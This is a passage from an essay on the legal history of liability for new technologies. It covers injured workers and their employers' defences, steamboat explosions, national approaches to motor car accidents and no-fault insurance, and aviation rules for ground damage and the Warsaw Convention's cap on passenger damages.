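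Reported appeals also leave out claims that were settled. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that insurance adjusters settling claims relied on traffic laws and rules of thumb about damages, and gave much less weight to fault than the formal law did. A historian reading only appeals from that period would misunderstand how most victims were paid. Trial-court files would help, but they lie in the basements of county courthouses and few historians have used them on a large scale. Appeals have also become harder to compare over time. A survey of tort cases in five states (Marquette Lawyer, 2022) reports that all five supreme courts drastically cut their caseloads after 1970, as they became freer to choose which cases to hear.

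### Injured workers

Schwartz's exception for workers covered some of the people whom the new industries injured most. According to figures in Gifford, accidents in Pennsylvania's anthracite coal mines in the 1850s and 1860s killed six per cent of the workforce each year, permanently crippled another six per cent, and caused serious but temporary injuries to six per cent more. At that rate, a miner had only slightly better than an even chance of surviving ten years of work.

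Negligence law should have given some injured workers a claim, but employers had three defences. A worker could not recover if he had accepted the risk, if his own carelessness had contributed to the accident, or if a fellow employee had caused it. In *Farwell v. Boston and Worcester Railroad* (1842), an engine driver lost a hand because another employee had set a switch wrongly. The Massachusetts court reasoned that his wages already compensated him for the dangers of the job, including his colleagues' mistakes. In a large company, nearly every careless act is a fellow employee's, so this defence spared employers most of the damages they would have owed for negligence.

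Schwartz at first treated these decisions as an anomaly. In 1989 he suggested that judges pitied seamen and identified with railway passengers, both of whom usually won, but felt no such sympathy for railway workers. Rabin finds this strained, because a railway worker hit by a train while out walking would have had an ordinary claim. He thinks judges saw injuries at work as part of the employment contract. Passengers also had a contract with the railway, but they inherited the special protection that the law had long given to customers of innkeepers and carriers. Rabin's explanation seems better, since it accounts for employers in general, and the defences were not confined to railways.

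The arrangement lasted until the early twentieth century, when most states replaced tort suits against employers with workers' compensation, a no-fault scheme in which employers pay limited benefits instead of full damages. White (2014), in *The Emergence and Doctrinal Development of Tort Law, 1870–1930*, attributes the change to the large number of workplace accidents and the tiny sums that victims recovered.

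New York's experience shows that an old liability rule can be hard to replace. In 1910 the state enacted a compulsory compensation scheme for dangerous trades. The next year its highest court struck the scheme down in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway*, holding that making employers pay without fault took their property without due process of law. Judges had come to treat a rule about accidents as a right that protected employers from the legislature. New York had to amend its constitution in 1913 before it could try again. By then many large employers favoured compensation because it replaced unpredictable jury awards with a cost they could insure. In terms of the previous section's example, K, the cost of tightening liability, fell once the industry got a limit on damages in exchange.

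### Does the technology select the rule?

Gifford thinks Horwitz and Schwartz both paid too much attention to which class the judges wanted to favour. In his model, the four conditions listed earlier, from the frequency of injuries to the technology's usefulness, determine whether the law settles on strict liability, negligence, or no-fault compensation with limited damages.

Even a strict liability rule costs little in total when injuries are rare and mild. But locomotives hit much harder than horses, and by the 1890s railway accidents were killing about 6,000 Americans a year and injuring 40,000. Gifford argues that courts required proof of fault because strict liability for all these accidents might have crippled an industry that most Americans admired. Factories then made injuries at work so common that case-by-case litigation became unworkable, which led to workers' compensation.

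The broad sequence fits, but it has at least three problems. The first is timing. *Brown v. Kendall* came in 1850, and Abraham and White date the surge in claims to well after the railways were established. Judges in 1850 would have had to foresee claims that the railways had not yet faced. Gifford replies that the witness rule affected only when the change came, and that over the long run the surge in claims still caused the change.

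The courts' treatment of passengers and workers is harder to explain with the model. The same train could injure both with the same force, and the railway was equally useful to society in either case. Yet courts gave passengers something close to strict liability and workers almost nothing. None of the four factors obviously explains so large a difference, but the victim's legal relationship to the company does.

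The model is closer to Horwitz's view than it might appear. If judges relaxed liability because paying full damages threatened a valued industry, they were subsidising that industry, whatever they felt about rich and poor. Gifford's four factors are a reasonable list of what lawmakers respond to, but they include no thresholds, so we cannot use them to predict when a rule will change. For example, workplace accidents were frequent, severe and hard to prove for decades before legislatures acted.

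### Exploding boilers

The law acted against the steamboat industry much sooner. Commercial steamboats had been running since 1807, and by 1850 accidents had destroyed 520 of them on American rivers, many through boiler explosions. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle*, which had held the record for the run to St Louis, blew up at Cincinnati moments after it left the dock. About 150 people died or disappeared.

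Congress passed the first Steamboat Act that July. Its safety provisions were weak. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and the Act required "suitable" lifesaving equipment without specifying what was suitable. Its liability provision was much stronger on paper. A passenger suing for negligence normally had to prove that someone had been careless, which was very difficult when the boiler was in pieces at the bottom of a river and the engineer was dead. Under the Act, the explosion was sufficient evidence of negligence unless the owner could show there had been none.

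This provision kept negligence as the legal standard, but when nobody knew what had happened, the owner lost instead of the passenger. Suppose that careless crews cause 60 of every 100 explosions, and that evidence survives in only 20 cases, 12 of them careless. If passengers must prove fault, they win those 12 cases. If owners must disprove it, passengers also win the 80 cases without evidence. In *Steamboat New World v. King* (1853), the Supreme Court ruled under the provision for a man who worked in the steamboat trade and was travelling free, as captains customarily allowed, because the owners could not show that their crew had taken proper care.

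Explosions continued, and Congress passed a stricter Act in 1852, thirty-three days after at least seventy people died in the loss of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson. The Act required pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. It also made the owner and master liable for a passenger's full damages if the harm came from a breach of its safety rules or from known defects in the hull or machinery. Passengers could now point to specific requirements instead of having to persuade a jury about what a careful steamboat owner would have done. Enforcement remained patchy until Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

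Steamboats were a large, useful industry with concentrated interests, so Olson's theory would have predicted that the industry could hold off a change like this. Dramatic accidents probably made the difference, since a single explosion could kill more people in a minute than a coal mine did in a year, and newspapers nationwide reported it. The gains for victims may have been smaller than the statutes suggest, because the boat that exploded was often a small owner's main asset. In 1851 Congress had also capped many shipowners' liability at the value of the ship after the accident, which for a wreck might be almost nothing. The cap did not cover river vessels until Congress extended it in 1886.

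### How courts absorb inventions

Graham's study begins with later inventions, from motor cars to Tasers, but its five themes can be tried on these older ones.

Graham warns that unusual early cases leave lasting rules. *Winterbottom* fits this well if one treats mass-produced goods as the innovation, since a dispute over the upkeep of a mail coach limited claims against factories for two generations. Graham also warns about analogies based on outward form. Judges relied on one when they treated a railway as a large stagecoach, and passengers benefited, so an analogy that ages badly can favour either side.

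Courts also find it hard to separate an invention's unreasonable risks from its benefits. The steamboat *Moselle* was dangerous partly because it was fast, and its passengers had paid for speed. A jury deciding whether the captain had run the engines too hard would also have to decide how fast a steamboat should go.

Legal uncertainty keeps early claims few, and a technology's first users have particular trouble winning them. Several things could explain this trouble. Someone who boards an experimental machine appears to have accepted its risks, a defence that nineteenth-century courts took seriously. Courts also have no established practice with which to compare the maker's conduct. An early user may not know whether the machine malfunctioned or simply worked that way, whereas a later user can point to thousands of similar machines that did not fail. These difficulties shrink as a technology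 spreads, which suggests that some of a new industry's protection from claims is temporary.

Henderson argues in *Tort vs. Technology* that modern American law still leaves innovators considerable room. He focuses mainly on "disruptive" innovation, which replaces an existing way of doing things instead of improving it. Critics say American product liability discourages such innovation, and Parchomovsky and Stein's argument about custom supports that view. Henderson answers that courts generally do not apply strict liability to a technology merely because it is new. When they apply negligence, they judge the defendant by what people could have known at the time. Courts also refuse to find a whole category of product defective. Someone hurt on a trampoline can argue that that trampoline was badly designed, but cannot win by arguing that nobody should sell trampolines.

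He does not try to measure how much innovation these rules produce, and he concedes that uncertainty makes negligence work to some extent like strict liability in practice. Still, the rules match the historical record better than the picture of a legal system hostile to inventors does. They also protect companies for different lengths of time. The bar on hindsight weakens with time, because once a danger becomes known, a company that carries on as before can be found careless. The rule about categories does not weaken, so the makers of an established product can rely on it however much people learn about the product's harms.

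## The motor car compared across countries

Cars appeared on roads in Europe and the United States in the 1890s, and by 1910 judges or legislators in several countries had begun to decide who should compensate people hit by cars. The machine was much the same everywhere but the rules differed, so the car comes closer than most technologies to a natural experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the countries also differed in how quickly cars spread and in their existing law.

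### Austria and Germany choose strict liability

Lower Austria issued the first motoring regulation in Austria-Hungary in 1899. Blasi (2016) reports that people warned at the time against restrictions that might endanger the "tender little plant" of motoring and the business growing up around it. Parliament still imposed strict liability through the Act of 9 August 1908, which made driver and owner jointly liable for deaths, injuries and damage to property (Državni zakonik, 1908). They could avoid liability only by proving that the victim or an outsider was at fault, or that proper care could not have prevented the accident and no failure of the car had contributed to it. If a thief was driving, the thief was liable instead of the owner. The victim also had first claim on any money the owner's liability insurer owed.

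Some gaps in the Act favoured motorists. It did not protect passengers who rode free, and it exempted cars that could not exceed 25 kilometres an hour, so a person hit by a slow car still had to prove fault. Victims also had only six months to claim once they knew who was responsible.

Germany followed on 3 May 1909 with an Act that made a car's keeper pay for an accident, up to a maximum amount, unless an "unavoidable event" caused it. Its lawmakers had a model in German railway law, since Prussia had made railways strictly liable in 1838 and the German Empire had done so in 1871 (von Gadow 2002, *Die Zähmung des Automobils durch die Gefährdungshaftung*, "The Taming of the Automobile by Strict Liability"). Zwischengas, an archive of classic-car literature, reproduces an example in which a chauffeur drives carelessly and his employer can show that he himself was not at fault. The chauffeur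 owes the victim full compensation, including money for pain and suffering, while the employer owes only 10,000 marks and a pension of 3,000 marks a year.

The German rule remains in force as section 7 of the Road Traffic Act. In 2002 lawmakers tightened it by replacing the "unavoidable event" defence with the narrower one of force majeure. The German Act replaced Austria's 1908 Act after Germany annexed the country in 1938. In a later judgment published on JUSLINE, an Austrian court corrected a defendant who was still relying on the 1908 Act's deadlines. Austria passed its own strict-liability law for railways and cars in 1959. The Austrian Supreme Court held in OGH (1974) that this law also covers accidents away from public roads, and it was still applying that ruling in 2007.

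### France changes course and Britain does not

France had no special statute for cars, so victims at first had to prove fault. In 1925 a lorry belonging to a department store overturned in Belfort and injured a girl named Lise Jand'heur. Her mother's lawyers relied on a sentence in the Civil Code of 1804 that makes people liable for harm caused by things in their keeping. The appeal court held that this did not cover a vehicle under a driver's control unless the vehicle was defective. In 1930 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, rejected that distinction. The keeper had to pay unless force majeure or some other outside cause had led to the accident, and could not avoid liability by showing that the driver had been careful or that the cause was unknown.

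In France, keepers could still ask for a reduction when the victim had been careless, until Parliament largely ended this in 1985. Under the 1985 Act, which is still in force, a pedestrian or passenger recovers in full for bodily injury unless the victim's own fault was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. Children under 16 and people over 70 lose the claim only if they deliberately sought the injury. A driver's own fault still counts against the driver.

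The English Court of Appeal rejected strict liability for motor buses in *Wing v London General Omnibus Company* (1909), a claim by a passenger hurt when a bus skidded on a greasy road. The court did not consider a bus so dangerous that its owner should have to pay without proof of negligence. Drivers in Britain have had to insure against injuring others since the early 1930s, but victims still have to prove fault. In 1978 a royal commission under Lord Pearson proposed no-fault payments for road injuries, financed by a levy on petrol, but no government enacted the proposal.

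### Who answers for a borrowed car

American motorists had little public goodwill at first. Pearl (2020) recounts in *Hands Off the Wheel* that crowds in New York attacked cars at least thirteen times in 1904. Even so, the courts treated cars and their owners leniently.

The case that later judges cited most often on the point began in Atlanta on 25 September 1905, when a car ran into a group of children on a street and killed nine-year-old Branch Lewis. Jain's *Dangerous Instrumentality* (2004) reconstructs the case. The driver, Percy Pybus, was 19 and had no licence. Clinton Amorous had lent him the car, which belonged to Clinton's father, Martin. Everyone agreed that Pybus had been careless, but others were more likely to have the $20,000 that the boy's mother, Rosa Lewis, claimed. She sued Martin Amorous and the two men who ran the garage where he kept the car.

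Her lawyers argued that Pybus had been acting for the owner. They also argued that a car is a "dangerous instrumentality", a category that included dynamite and savage animals, so its owner should be liable for the harm it causes, whoever is driving. The Georgia Court of Appeals rejected both arguments in *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907). It held that cars did not belong with "bad dogs, vicious bulls, evil-disposed mules", and that the danger lay in "the ferocity of those who drive them". If the accident had happened in Vienna after the Austrian Act took effect in November 1908, Martin Amorous would have had to pay unless he could show that Pybus had taken the car over at his own expense and risk.

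Jain argues that judges wrongly compared the car to horses, carriages and bicycles, and that comparing it to steamboats and railways would have led them to see a dangerous system whose operators should bear its costs. They would not have needed a statute, since by Jain's account courts held in 1824 that steamboats were dangerous enough to carry full liability. Ranney (2022), in *Exploring the Fault Lines*, agrees that the dangerous-instrumentality label would have fitted easily into existing tort law, though nearly every state refused it. Jain also sees a source of bias in the judges' heavy reliance on Xenophon Huddy's treatise on motoring law, first published in 1906, which favoured motorists.

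Florida was the exception. In *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), its supreme court held that a car on the road is a dangerous instrumentality, so an owner who lets someone else drive it is liable for that person's negligence. Despite the label, the victim still has to prove careless driving, but gains a second defendant who is more likely to have money. The doctrine survives, though Florida caps what a private owner owes for a borrower's driving, and in 2005 Congress pre-empted state laws of this kind for rental companies that had done nothing wrong themselves. Olson's theory would have predicted that rental firms would get broader protection than private owners.

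Elsewhere courts and legislatures moved towards owner liability in smaller steps. From about 1912 some courts presumed that a relative driving the family car with permission was on the owner's business. A Tennessee judge defended this "family-purpose" doctrine in 1918 by arguing that owners who expected to pay damages would choose drivers more carefully. Nearly half the states rejected the doctrine. Some legislatures made owners liable for anyone they lent a car to, or made parents liable for teenagers whose licences they had sponsored.

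In the 1910s and 1920s many legislatures also protected drivers by passing guest statutes, which stopped passengers who rode free from suing the driver except in cases such as drunkenness or deliberate harm. Supporters feared fraud, since a driver has little reason to dispute a friend's claim when an insurer will pay it. Oregon's statute had no exceptions, and the state's supreme court struck it down. From the late 1950s many courts returned to the ordinary standard of care, and most states have since given up their guest statutes.

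### Insurance and the plans to replace negligence

A right to sue is worth little against a driver with no money. Between 1928 and 1932 a committee at Columbia University studied how accident victims had fared. Dougherty's *Report of the Committee to Study Compensation for Automobile Accidents* gives the sample as 8,800 accidents in places from Boston to San Francisco. In *The Merits of the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan*, Shippen Lewis, the lawyer who directed the study, set out what the victims had received.

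| Injury | Received something: insured driver | Received something: uninsured driver | Losses covered: insured driver | Losses covered: uninsured driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary disability | 86% | 27% | 69% | 11% |
| Permanent disability | 96% | 21% | 63% | 5% |
| Death | 88% | 17% | 77% | 7% |

"Losses" here means little more than medical or funeral bills and wages lost up to the time of the interview. Insured drivers were also richer than uninsured ones, so insurance does not explain the whole gap. But in Boston and Worcester, where the law required insurance, insurers paid something in 92 per cent of 1,749 cases. For those victims, negligence law already worked much like no-fault compensation.

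In 1929 Massachusetts was the only state with compulsory insurance, and only 27.3 per cent of American vehicles carried liability cover. Insurers were the main opponents of extending the requirement, even though they would have sold the policies. Shippen Lewis thought they feared that a state which made people buy insurance would soon start selling it. They also disliked that a political appointee set premiums in Massachusetts, because motorists had many more votes than insurance companies. The Harvard Crimson's *Give the Little Car a Break* describes a rival proposal based on New Hampshire law, which let people drive uninsured but barred those who caused accidents from the road until they had paid. Nearly every state now requires insurance, though New Hampshire still does not for most drivers.

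The Columbia committee wanted to go further and abandon negligence. Under its 1932 plan, every owner would carry insurance that paid for injuries the car caused, whoever was at fault. Victims would receive medical costs and a share of lost wages on a fixed scale, with nothing for pain and suffering. They would also lose the right to sue. If two cars collided, each owner's insurer would pay the passengers in that owner's car and the driver of the other. The committee estimated that, on New York's generous scale of benefits, the plan would cost at most 61 per cent more than compulsory liability insurance in Massachusetts.

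P. Tecumseh Sherman, counsel to the insurers' trade association, made their case in *Grounds for Opposing the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan*. He objected that a robber who ran into traffic while escaping and collided with a careful driver could collect a pension for life from that driver's insurer. Supporters cited strict liability in Europe as a precedent, but Sherman answered that European laws still took account of the victim's fault, which was true of the Austrian and German Acts. He also argued that workers' compensation ended naturally when the worker returned to a wage, whereas it was hard to tell when an injured housewife or pensioner had recovered. These were real defects, though drafters could have fixed some of them. Shippen Lewis suggested starting with pedestrians alone.

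A New York bill based on the plan failed in 1938, and no other state legislature considered one. Ranney's main explanation is that car owners, unlike employers paying for workers' compensation, had no customers to whom they could pass on the cost. The number of owners must have mattered too. Americans had registered 8 million cars by 1920 and 27 million by 1940, so a legislator who voted for the plan would have raised costs for much of the electorate. Austrian and German lawmakers had acted when only a small, wealthy group owned cars.

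The idea returned in 1965, when the law professors Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell proposed a compromise. Each driver's own insurer would pay for medical bills and lost wages up to $10,000 a person, regardless of fault, and victims would give up the first $5,000 of any claim for pain and suffering. Suppose a crash costs someone $4,000 in bills and wages and causes pain that a jury would value at $3,000. Under the plan the victim gets about $4,000 regardless of fault, instead of the $7,000 or nothing that negligence law would award depending on who was at fault.

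Massachusetts adopted a no-fault law in 1970, and about sixteen states had one by 1976. Trial lawyers and bar associations fought these laws because they could lose fees in every case without a dispute over fault. A bill for national standards passed the Senate in 1974 but went no further. Engstrom (2011), in *Sunlight and Settlement Mills*, points out that no state ever enacted a pure no-fault law. Victims with serious injuries in every state could still sue. Insurers also helped weaken the campaign for no-fault. According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, they stopped resisting comparative fault, which reduces a careless victim's award instead of cancelling it, because a fairer negligence rule made no-fault less attractive.

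Insurance Journal (2010) reports a RAND finding that injury costs under no-fault were 12 per cent higher than in tort states in 1987 and 73 per cent higher in 2004, mainly because medical claims had grown. RAND's *No-Fault Automobile Insurance* concludes that higher premiums eroded political support for the laws. Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado were among the states that abandoned no-fault, while New Jersey and Pennsylvania let drivers choose. *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) finds that households spent 12 per cent less on car insurance after repeal. Lower premiums may also mean that some victims receive less, so the saving alone does not show that repeal was an improvement.

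By then the two sides had partly switched positions. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group hostile to no-fault, says that industry opposition blocked repeal in Massachusetts in 1992 and in Hawaii in 1995 and 1996. Florida's legislature voted to repeal the state's no-fault law in 2021, but the governor vetoed the bill. When legislators tried again in 2025, insurers and medical lobbyists opposed them and the state's trial lawyers supported them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurance industry and medical lobbyists oppose bill that eliminates Florida's no-fault auto*. Doctors and clinics have a stake in the law because no-fault insurance pays them directly for crash injuries. Another repeal bill died in committee on 13 March 2026, according to LegiScan's *FL S0522* (2026).

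### The carmaker loses its shield

American drivers kept their negligence rule, but carmakers lost much of their early protection. For the first two decades of motoring, the *Winterbottom* rule usually protected them from claims by people who had bought a car through a dealer. Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and not inspected it properly. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo held for New York's highest court that a maker must take care with any product that will endanger life if carelessly made, whoever buys it. The chief judge dissented, arguing that a car, unlike an exploding coffee urn, was not dangerous by nature.

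The change spread slowly. Ranney notes that Minnesota's supreme court had reached a similar result in 1892, and that no other state's highest court followed *MacPherson* in abolishing the restriction until 1927. Carmakers also protected themselves by contract. The major American manufacturers all used the same printed warranty, which limited their liability to replacing defective parts. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's supreme court refused to enforce that limit against a woman whose nearly new Plymouth had swerved into a wall. California's supreme court ruled similarly four years later in *Vandermark v. Ford*.

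In those cases a defect had caused the crash. Lawyers next asked whether a maker should also pay when someone else caused the crash but the car's design made the injuries worse. A federal appeals court said no in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966) because collisions are not a car's intended purpose. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision had driven the steering column into the driver's head, and another federal appeals court held that the maker could be liable because makers know that many of their cars will crash. Most courts adopted this "crashworthiness" rule, and the *Evans* court abandoned its position in 1977. The maker owes only for the additional harm. If a crash would have cost the driver $20,000 in a sensibly designed car but cost $200,000 in the actual one, the maker owes $180,000.

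In the same years, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which let federal officials set safety standards for new cars but stated that meeting a standard did not exempt a maker from tort liability. The Supreme Court nevertheless held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that federal regulation pre-empted some tort claims. It barred a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because regulators had deliberately let makers choose among several kinds of restraint. Private suits have exposed dangers that the regulator missed. Jotwell's review describes how the parents of Brook Melton, who died in a Chevrolet in 2010, uncovered a faulty ignition switch that could cut power to the brakes and airbags. Federal officials already had data showing a suspicious pattern of airbag failures.

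The courts extended carmakers' liability further for people inside cars than for people outside them. Jain describes cases from the 1950s and 1960s in which children ran into the sharp edges of parked cars and their families lost their lawsuits, and argues that pedestrians still cannot hold makers responsible for designs that worsen their injuries. Carmakers' liability also remains mainly a form of negligence, according to the Cato Institute's 2019 article *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents?* Even so, judges imposed a new liability on one of the country's largest industries about seventy years after it began selling cars.

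### Legal tradition or lock-in?

Whether the original allocation of liability lasted, the first test, depends on the defendant. For drivers and keepers, Germany, Austria and Britain still use the kind of rule they had chosen by 1909. In France, injured people no longer had to prove that the keeper was at fault, and in the United States they no longer needed a contract with the maker to sue for negligence. American drivers are a mixed case, because the negligence rule survived but insurance changed who paid.

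Conditions changed greatly everywhere. In the United States, annual road deaths rose from 12,500 in 1920 to 54,600 in 1970, although deaths per 10,000 registered cars fell from about 15 to about 6. Insurance also removed much of the worry that one accident would ruin a careful owner, which had been a good argument against strict liability. Germany chose strict liability when cars were an unusual danger on the road and has kept it now that they are ordinary. Rules that favor victims and rules that favor motorists have both lasted longer than the conditions in which lawmakers adopted them.

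The third test is whether the deployed industry kept a rule in place. Insurers and trial lawyers, whose business depended on how accident claims worked, did more than carmakers to defend negligence, and insurers and medical providers later defended no-fault. The RAND figures give a simpler explanation than lock-in for why no-fault stopped spreading, which is that it cost more than its supporters had promised. The strongest evidence that deployment created an obstacle is the contrast between the small group that paid in 1909 and the mass of American motorists who would have paid in 1938. The French case weakens this evidence, since France imposed near-strict liability when it already had more than a million motor vehicles, but it did so through judges, who did not need drivers' votes.

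Each country began by extending the law it already had. This explains the starting rules better than timing does, because cars arrived at about the same time in all five countries. Germany and Austria already had strict liability for railways, France had a broad sentence in its Civil Code, and English and American judges had long applied negligence to collisions between carriages. Existing law explains the later changes less well. The French sentence was 126 years old when judges used it to decide Lise Jand'heur's case. Florida and Georgia inherited the same common law but adopted different rules. New Zealand inherited English negligence law and replaced it in the 1970s.

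A legal tradition can itself begin as an early rule for a new technology. Prussia passed its railway law in November 1838, within weeks of the opening of its first line, from Berlin to Potsdam. The strict liability that German lawmakers extended to cars in 1909 began with that law and had survived seventy years of railway building.

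## Aviation: one industry under two opposite early rules

In 1911, eight years after the Wright brothers first flew, Connecticut passed the first American statute on aeroplanes. It made every "aeronaut", and anyone who employed one, liable for all the injuries a flight caused, even if neither had been careless. In 1929, by contrast, diplomats in Warsaw agreed on a treaty that limited what an airline owed for a passenger killed or injured on an international flight to about $8,300. The early rules therefore favoured people on the ground over passengers. Most American states had abandoned the first rule by the 1980s, while the treaty's cap lasted some seventy years.

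### Damage on the ground

Lawyers disagreed about strict liability for aeroplanes from the start. *Civil Aviation* (Binzer, 1945) quotes an American Bar Association committee that advised in 1911 against holding aviators to any greater liability than railway or shipping companies. Massachusetts tried a compromise in 1913, presuming that the operator of an aircraft that did damage was negligent unless the operator proved otherwise. It dropped that presumption in 1919.

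The strict rule spread anyway, through the Uniform Aeronautics Act, a model law that a national commission offered to state legislatures in 1922. Section 5 made an aircraft's owner liable for injuries to people or property below, unless the victim's own negligence had contributed. According to Justice Callow in the Washington case *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), twenty-three states adopted the Act, but not all of them kept section 5 intact. Binzer notes that Missouri and Montana left it out, and that Arizona required proof of negligence when a forced landing caused the damage. Idaho switched to ordinary negligence law in 1931, by which time Connecticut, which had started the trend toward strict liability, had also switched. The commission withdrew the model law in 1943 as "obsolete", and by 1945 only eighteen states still had the strict rule.

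South Carolina was one of them. A government aeroplane crashed and exploded on Sandy Praylou's land there, destroying a barn and livestock and seriously injuring three of the Praylou children. Parker (1953), in *United States v. Praylou*, remarked that it is generally impossible to establish with any certainty why an aeroplane has fallen. In a negligence state, that uncertainty could have defeated the family's claim, but South Carolina's rule did not require proof of negligence.

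### The garage in West Seattle

On 19 December 1984 a small aeroplane ran out of fuel on its way back to Seattle and crash-landed on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage, causing $3,199.89 in damage. Cox Aircraft, the owner, had recently replaced the piston engine with a turbine, and federal approval of the fuel system was still pending. Cox and the pilot blamed a defective valve made by another company. Washington had no statute on liability for ground damage from aircraft, so its supreme court had to choose between negligence and strict liability. Boeing, which built its aircraft in the state, filed a brief supporting negligence, and the state's trial lawyers filed one supporting strict liability.

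The *Restatement of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law, supported the trial lawyers' position. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Its section on ground damage made the operator of an aircraft strictly liable, and the owner too if the owner had permitted the flight. The court refused to adopt the section by five votes to four. Callow, writing for the majority, treated the section as one application of a general rule about "abnormally dangerous" activities and applied that rule's six factors to flying.

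Callow found no high degree of risk, since air travel was far safer than driving. A crash on a house could do great harm, but government regulation and better technology meant that reasonable care could reduce the danger enough. Flying was also common, there was good reason to fly over towns, and the value of flying to the community outweighed its dangers. Passengers had to prove negligence, and Callow found it odd to excuse people on the ground from doing so. Aeroplanes crash because of birds, lightning, metal fatigue, bad repairs and much else, and Callow thought the loss should fall on whoever was shown to be at fault. Crosby might still get help from *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from an accident of a kind that rarely happens without it.

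Justice Brachtenbach, dissenting in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company*, asked who should bear the loss when neither side was careless, the person who chose to fly or the garage owner. The same court had already held a wine seller strictly liable when a glass shattered in a customer's hand. Brachtenbach borrowed a test from the law professor Vold. Under that test, negligence is a fair rule between two drivers because both benefit from the road and each endangers the other. An aeroplane endangers a householder who poses no danger to it and gets nothing from the flight, so the flyer should pay regardless of fault.

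Brachtenbach also attacked the majority's facts. The comparison with driving relied on the record of scheduled airlines, but private and other non-airline flying had more than six times the airlines' accident rate. The non-airline rate had barely moved, from 9.86 accidents per 100,000 hours in 1980 to 9.56 in 1984. The textbook that Callow cited for the usefulness of *res ipsa loquitur* also called the doctrine "notoriously unsuccessful" in airline crash cases. The Institute had considered the majority's view in the 1960s, when its draft proposed negligence for normal flight. Nine of the thirteen expert advisers objected, and the Institute kept strict liability.

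The dissent's best point is about the cost of proof. To recover $3,199.89, Crosby now had to prove what had gone wrong in an experimental fuel system, while the aircraft's owner and a parts maker used engineers to blame each other. If one expert charged Crosby more than he could recover, winning would have left him worse off than giving up. Callow may well have been right that flying was no longer unusually dangerous, but that did not make the cause of a crash easier to explain.

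By the court's count, only six states still had strict liability for ground damage in 1987: Delaware, Hawaii, Minnesota, New Jersey, South Carolina and Vermont. Those states applied it to the owner, not the operator.

### The British version survives

Britain adopted strict liability for aeroplanes at about the same time as the American states and has kept it ever since. A government committee recommended the rule in 1918 and Parliament enacted it in 1920, eleven years after the Court of Appeal had refused to apply strict liability to motor buses. The rule is now in section 76 of the *Civil Aviation Act 1982*. Anyone on the ground who suffers loss or damage from an aircraft, or from something falling out of it, can recover from the owner without proving negligence, unless the victim's own negligence contributed. The owner can then claim the money back from whoever was legally to blame. If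 the owner has hired the aircraft out for more than fourteen days without a crew, the hirer takes the owner's place.

In Britain, Cox would have had to pay for Crosby's roof even while the engineers disagreed, and could then have tried to recover the money from the valve's maker.

### The passenger cap

Before the Warsaw Convention, a passenger's rights depended on which country's law applied, and it was often hard to tell. A court might look to the nationality or home of the passenger or the airline, or to the country where the ticket was bought or the accident happened. *The regime for international air carrier liability* (Grigorieff, 2021) gives the example of ticket clauses that freed the airline from all liability, which British law upheld and French law did not.

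The treaty replaced this with one set of rules, in force from 1933. An airline was liable for a passenger's death or injury unless it proved it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the damage. In return, it owed at most 125,000 gold francs (about $8,300). The limit applied unless the passenger's side proved "wilful misconduct", roughly a deliberate or reckless disregard of a known danger. Wright (1957), in *The Warsaw Convention's Damages Limitations*, found that claimants had proved this twice in 27 years.

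The drafters said openly that they wanted to help a young industry raise capital. American airlines had carried only 52,934 passengers in 1928, and one crash could bankrupt a small company. The United States took no official part in the drafting. It became interested in 1933, when the Commerce Department consulted the airlines and found that every American operator with international routes strongly favoured joining the treaty and that no airline objected. According to Wright, the government seems to have refused requests from the travelling public to be heard. Secretary of State Cordell Hull told the Senate that a liability cap would give airlines a firmer basis for obtaining insurance and might eventually lower fares. The Senate approved the treaty in June 1934.

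Airlines later described the treaty as an exchange in which passengers gave up large awards but no longer had to prove fault. Wright thought this was a bad bargain for Americans, because most American courts already inferred negligence from a crash under *res ipsa loquitur*. If so, Americans had given up nearly all their damages for a benefit they already had. Passengers whose tickets disclaimed all liability under British law gained more from the treaty.

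By the 1950s the cap was hard to defend as help for an infant industry. American airlines carried 11,472 international passengers in 1929 and 3.4 million in 1955. The U.S. Senate's *Convention for International Carriage by Air* (2000) includes a State Department history of more than four decades of efforts to raise the cap. At The Hague in 1955, governments agreed to double it to $16,600. The State Department tried to pair the increase with compulsory accident insurance for passengers, but Congress would not pass the insurance requirement, and the Hague amendment lapsed for the United States.

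In November 1965 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the treaty unless the limit rose to at least $75,000. In 1966 every major carrier serving the country signed an agreement to pay up to $75,000 for a passenger on a flight to, from or through the United States, and to stop using proper care as a defense. In return the government withdrew its notice. Robinson, in *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of September 1, 1983*, concluded that the airlines had signed the agreement in order to preserve the limit. The case arose after Soviet military aircraft destroyed a Korean airliner in 1983. The victims' families argued that the airline had lost its protection because the tickets announced the limit in 8-point type and the 1966 agreement called for 10-point, but the court disagreed.

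The cap produced some arbitrary results. Kennelly (1975), in *Aviation Law*, describes a death on a domestic American flight, where no treaty limit applied. If the passenger had held a ticket through to London, the airline might have owed only $75,000.

In 1971 governments tried again, proposing a $100,000 limit that would apply even in cases of wilful misconduct. The amendment could not take effect without the United States, and the Senate declined to approve a later version in 1981 and again afterwards. The airlines eventually waived the existing limit entirely, in agreements that the American government approved in 1997. By June 2000, carriers representing more than ninety per cent of the industry had signed. *The Time Has Come* (2002), a history by lawyers who act for victims, reports that families then received more money and reached settlements sooner. The Montreal Convention, a 1999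 treaty in force since 2003, adopted much the same terms.

To compare the amounts, suppose a passenger's death causes one family a provable loss of $500,000 and there was no wilful misconduct.

| Rule | Airline cannot show that it took proper care | Airline proves that it was not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, 1929 | $8,300 | 0 |
| The Hague, 1955 | $16,600 | 0 |
| Airlines' agreement, 1966 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
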